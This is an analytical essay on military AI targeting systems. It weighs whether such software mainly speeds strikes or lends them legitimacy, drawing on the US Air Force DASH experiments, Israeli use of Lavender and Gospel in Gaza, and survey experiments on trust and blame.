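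If speed is the main effect, an office should process fewer targets when it switches the software off, whether staff call the software an AI or a database. If justification is the main effect, people should accept a decision more readily when they believe an AI produced it, even if a clerk with a checklist did. The agency would have little reason to find out how well the checklist performs, and people would likely place some of the blame for a fatal mistake on the software. Officials can also use the label without machine learning. In Xinjiang, they promoted what seem to have been largely if-then rules as prediction.

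The same AI system can both speed targeting decisions and justify them. An army that requires a file on every target can strike only as fast as its staff complete the files. Software that completes them faster allows more strikes and supplies the paperwork that justifies each one.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best public measurements of speed come from three US Air Force experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies built software that drew up battle plans, and the Air Force compared these with plans made by military crews. The Air Force published the least about the first experiment, in which it claimed a sevenfold increase in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

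| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets already identified | Plan responses to varied problems, from airstrikes to protecting a drifting ship |
| Time taken by crews | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Crews' plans judged workable | Not published | 48% |
| Software's plans judged workable | "On par" with crews; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

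The DASH 2 times, which amount to a 400-fold difference in plans per minute, come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the software's plans would work, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

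That is about 300 solutions per problem. If 70% were workable, 90 would not be, and a person would need five hours to check all 300 at a minute each. A commander needs one good plan, or perhaps three, so the time to the first workable plan matters more than the total number. In DASH 3, if a crew took 19 minutes over each plan and 48% of its plans were workable, it would have needed about 40 minutes on average to produce a workable one, compared with about a minute for the best tool.

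Seven teams took part in DASH 3, but the official figures that Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* give the share of workable plans only for the best tool. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that this tool's developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so the software could use them. The crews had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside the crews' normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software was therefore better prepared for the test than the crews were. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

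The Air Force also did not report testing a simpler program. For decades, operational researchers have written software to match weapons with targets, and such a program might also have outperformed a tired crew using spreadsheets.

Still, a drop from 19 minutes to less than one is strong evidence that software speeds up planning. It is not evidence about identification, because someone had already decided what the targets were in DASH 2, and a plan for bombing a building can be perfect even if the building is not military. Planning errors are also easier to catch than identification errors, because staff can check a plan against an aircraft's range and fuel.

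### How faster approval can cause more errors

The number of people or buildings wrongly approved as targets depends on both output and accuracy:

wrongful approvals = approvals × share of approvals that are wrong

If software triples output and halves the error rate, wrongful approvals rise by 50% (3 × ½ = 1.5). The table gives an invented example.

| | Before | Faster and more accurate | More accurate, same output |
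|---|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Share wrong | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongly approved | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Correctly approved | 80 | 270 | 90 |

An army can halve its error rate and still wrongly attack more people than before if it approves enough additional targets. For example, an army that approves 100 targets with a 20% error rate wrongly approves 20. If it triples its approvals to 300 and halves the error rate to 10%, it wrongly approves 30. To keep wrongful approvals at 20, it would have to cut the error rate to 6.7%, a third of its old level.

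A commander might reply that hitting 270 real targets instead of 80 could end the war sooner. This is a good reason if the extra targets matter militarily, but a weak one if they are junior members whom the army previously didn't consider worth a strike.

Bystander deaths can outweigh both effects. Suppose each strike kills two civilians near the target, and each wrongly approved target adds one more civilian death. Civilian deaths then rise from 220 to 630, and only 30 of the 630 result from wrong identification.

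Faster approval does not necessarily increase the total number of strikes. An army with a fixed list of 1,000 targets would only finish the list earlier, and better accuracy would then reduce the number of wrongful strikes. But Israeli officers described lowering Lavender's threshold when they ran short of names, so their list grew with demand. In Iran, aircraft and missiles seem to have limited the pace of strikes more than approvals did, so American staff could in principle have used the time they saved to check old records.

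### Ben Daniel's argument about Gaza

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, combines the two claims. He argues that Israel's government wanted more destruction than the army had targets to justify, and that AI supplied the missing targets. Because each target was approved separately, mass bombing looked like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so the approvals revealed little about the bombing as a whole. He concludes that without AI, Israel could not have killed on this scale or given the killing legal approval inside the army's strike rooms.

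His evidence for the shortage comes from an exchange reported by the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu answered, and he told Halevi to bring down buildings. If the account is accurate, the government's demand exceeded the supply, and the army treated the approved list as a limit despite the prime minister's objection. With a faster supply of approved targets, the army could have struck more of them without bypassing approval.

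The evidence that AI made the scale possible is less clear. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, at least 2.9 times the 2014 rate, but a far smaller increase than the army's claims about the Gospel's output suggest. The pace was also highest at the start, averaging 750 targets a day over the first two days and about 410 over the next 33.

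These figures are consistent with a system that kept the bombing from slowing further as the prepared list of targets ran out. They do not show how many of the 15,000 targets came from software, or how many the army could have found by hand under looser rules. Ben Daniel's case is strongest for junior militants, because officers had previously spent weeks on each file for a strike on a home and could not have prepared tens of thousands of them.

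The army's public defence partly supports his point about separate decisions. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, Ben Kimon (2026) reports the army's position that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide. According to i24NEWS (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses had served only in the first. If so, the witnesses may not have seen later checks on the weapon or on nearby civilians. But a commander at a later stage who relied on the same intelligence file would be unlikely to notice if it named the wrong man.

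The army defended its strikes by pointing to human judgement and played down the role of AI, but it has sometimes praised the software too. In a statement to The Washington Post, quoted on Slashdot, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but it gave no figures. 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine* recounts that army spokesman Daniel Hagari acknowledged that the emphasis in the bombing was on damage and not on accuracy, which is also hard to reconcile with the army's claim.

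The AI label may not have reassured senior army leaders, because they may not have seen it. A former senior officer said that reports to them did not state whether intelligence came from analysts or from AI, according to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald. Leaders who didn't know the source might have given a file that software produced in seconds the same weight as one an analyst had built over weeks. In that case, the file itself would have made the decision seem legitimate, and omitting the label would have helped it do so.

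The legal part of the argument does not depend on AI. If a rule allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, 1,000 approved strikes could kill 15,000 civilians without any single strike breaking the rule. The army denies having such a rule, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that legal officers take part in targeting decisions. Either way, someone would have to add up the expected deaths across all strikes to see the total.

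Ben Daniel also argues that turning a person into a score makes him easier to kill. This is plausible, but Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* points out that scholars had made similar claims about drones without testing them.

### Khlaaf on accountability

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, makes a related argument about blame. In July 2026 her institute and Airwars published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which follows a fictional attack through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. It explains how an error at one stage can pass into the next, but because the attack is fictional, it cannot show how often this happens.

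Khlaaf said in an interview about the project that AI systems "are often used to launder accountability" (Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*). In her account, officers under time pressure approve what the software recommends, and after a mistake nobody can establish whether bad data, an invented output or a human choice caused it, so nobody has to answer for it. She accepts that AI speeds up operations, but has called speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" because the models are so inaccurate (AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*).

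Khlaaf puts the systems' baseline accuracy at 30% to 60% and considers this little different from indiscriminate targeting. The range resembles the published figures for Maven's image recognition, the newest of which date from 2024, and should not be applied to every kind of model. The comparison with indiscriminate targeting is also too harsh statistically. If one in 10,000 patches of a satellite image contains a tank, and 30% of the patches a model flags contain one, the model does 3,000 times better than random choice. Seven in ten flagged patches would still contain no tank, which is reason enough not to fire at all of them.

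In her example from Gaza, a language model translating Arabic confused a word for a payment with "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result. Someone caught the mistake during human review, but it is unknown how many similar mistakes, if any, reviewers missed.

The evidence on blame is mixed, but after fatal errors, military officials have less often used AI as an excuse than denied or played down its role. Central Command did so after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and after the strike on the Minab school. The leaked account of the Minab investigation is a partial exception because it listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

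Attention can shift to the software without any effort by the military. The essay *Kill Chain* observes that within days of the Minab strike, coverage focused on whether Anthropic's model Claude had selected the school. This drew attention away from the outdated target record.

Khlaaf's strongest argument concerns tracing errors. Central Command later admitted it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved in the strike that killed al-Rawi. Without that information, investigators cannot hold anyone responsible for relying on the software or rule out the software as a cause.

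### Experiments on approval, trust and blame

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to follow the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This is evidence against the idea that an AI label makes strikes seem more acceptable to the people who approve them. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

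This is important evidence against the simplest version of the legitimation claim, because the participants came from the army at the centre of the debate. It conflicts with the testimony of officers who approved Lavender's names in seconds. The setting may explain the difference, since an experiment does not reproduce weeks of war or superiors shouting for more targets. The effect of explanations is also consistent with a narrower claim, that listing reasons beside a score makes people more willing to act on it, which is an improvement only if the recommendation is right.

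An Australian experiment found that AI labels, whether correct or wrong, made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 video clips each, in which a stranger who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. Some clips had correct AI labels on the objects, some had wrong ones and some had none.

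The experiment split 972 decisions three ways, so it could have missed an effect of several percentage points. But the trainees could see what the person was holding, which is probably why they ignored the labels. An officer who sees only a name and a score can't check the score that way.

Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong, but their experiment did not find the deference this would produce. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment did vary whether advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and people followed a well-tested human most often.

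For the public, the AI label seems to shift blame but also reduce trust. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how the work was divided between a machine and a person. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less if the machine had more autonomy, but they also trusted the operator less. The degree of autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was.

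The fall in blame supports the "nobody's fault" part of the legitimation claim, at least for operators. The reliability result counts against the idea that people see a machine's decisions as more objective. People may also blame the general who chose the system instead of the operator, so overall blame may not fall.

A government could benefit if people saw civilian deaths as accidents. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* summarises six survey experiments by Roblin, who found that support for using force fell when deaths were foreseeable rather than accidental. Calling a death a software error could make it seem accidental. But an army that knows that one in ten names on its list is wrong can foresee that it will kill the wrong people.

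How an official describes the technology also affects approval. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites an American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons described as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when they were described as offensive and no more effective. The higher figure reflects claims about benefits, so it does not show that the word "AI" alone raises support. In a Japanese survey cited in the same review, people showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

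The American results may not carry over to other countries or other enemies. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* says that most experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval.

### Legal responsibility, records and earlier bombing

Defenders of these systems reply that AI leaves the law unchanged and that the commander who orders a strike remains responsible for it. Some critics of the bombing in Gaza agree. RUSI's commentary blames failures of accuracy "solely on human choices", and experts interviewed by +972 Magazine attributed the destruction to human decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says "humans should remain accountable",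 though she also thinks AI could help militaries harm fewer civilians.

This settles who should answer for a strike, but not whether anyone does. Militaries had ways to excuse mistakes before AI. Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that the phrase "honest errors" has been used to excuse people involved in drone killings without justification. The inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike found no violation of the laws of war, even though there was no algorithm to blame. So when nobody faces consequences for an AI-assisted strike, the software may have made little difference.

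Software can also make review easier. A program can record its score, its inputs and the time an officer spent on a target, while an analyst's hunch may leave no record. RUSI's commentary argues that a stated level of certainty could make targeting more transparent if analysts and commanders understand how the model reached it. This advantage depends on militaries keeping the records and using them. They don't always do so, as with the Israeli reports that omitted the source of intelligence and the American strikes that nobody can link to AI.

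High-volume bombing also predates AI, so an air force does not need machine learning to destroy a city. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* notes that American bombing in Vietnam caused many civilian casualties. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* cites a comparison of the destruction in Gaza with that of Dresden, Hamburg and Cologne in the Second World War.

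But the bombers of the 1940s attacked whole districts and didn't need a separate justification for each house. An army that accepts a duty to identify individual military targets needs files on thousands of targets to bomb on a similar scale. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that AI made the destruction physically possible, but AI may still have made it possible within the army's own rules.

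### Tests that could separate the two claims

An agency's conduct can show which effect it values, even when the details of its system are secret.

- **It compares the model with a simple rule.** An agency that wants accuracy has a reason to test both on lists of the same length and publish the result. If secrecy prevents this, it can give the result to a parliamentary committee or an outside auditor.
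- **It records when it used AI.** Each strike file should include the model's version, its score and any evidence that staff gathered independently. An agency that cannot produce this cannot learn from its mistakes.
- **It keeps its thresholds fixed when commanders demand more targets.** If the threshold falls on days when names run short, the demand for strikes is helping to decide who counts as a militant.
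- **It spends some of the time saved on checking.** Suppose software cuts the work on each target from an hour to ten minutes. Staff who approve six times as many targets have used all the gain for speed. Staff who approve twice as many have 20 minutes per target left for looking at new evidence.

Failing one of these tests does not prove that an agency wants AI mainly to justify its decisions. Poor record-keeping may be due to neglect, and a new kind of intelligence can be a good reason to change a threshold. That motive becomes more likely if an agency fails several tests and still cites the system's accuracy in public.

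An army could measure the label's effect using old cases in which it now knows whether the target was correct. It would give reviewers identical files, but tell half the reviewers that an AI had selected the targets and the other half that an analyst had. With 400 decisions under each label, a gap of ten percentage points in approval would be too large to attribute to chance. If reviewers approved more wrong targets under the AI label, they would be trusting the files more because of the label than the evidence justified.
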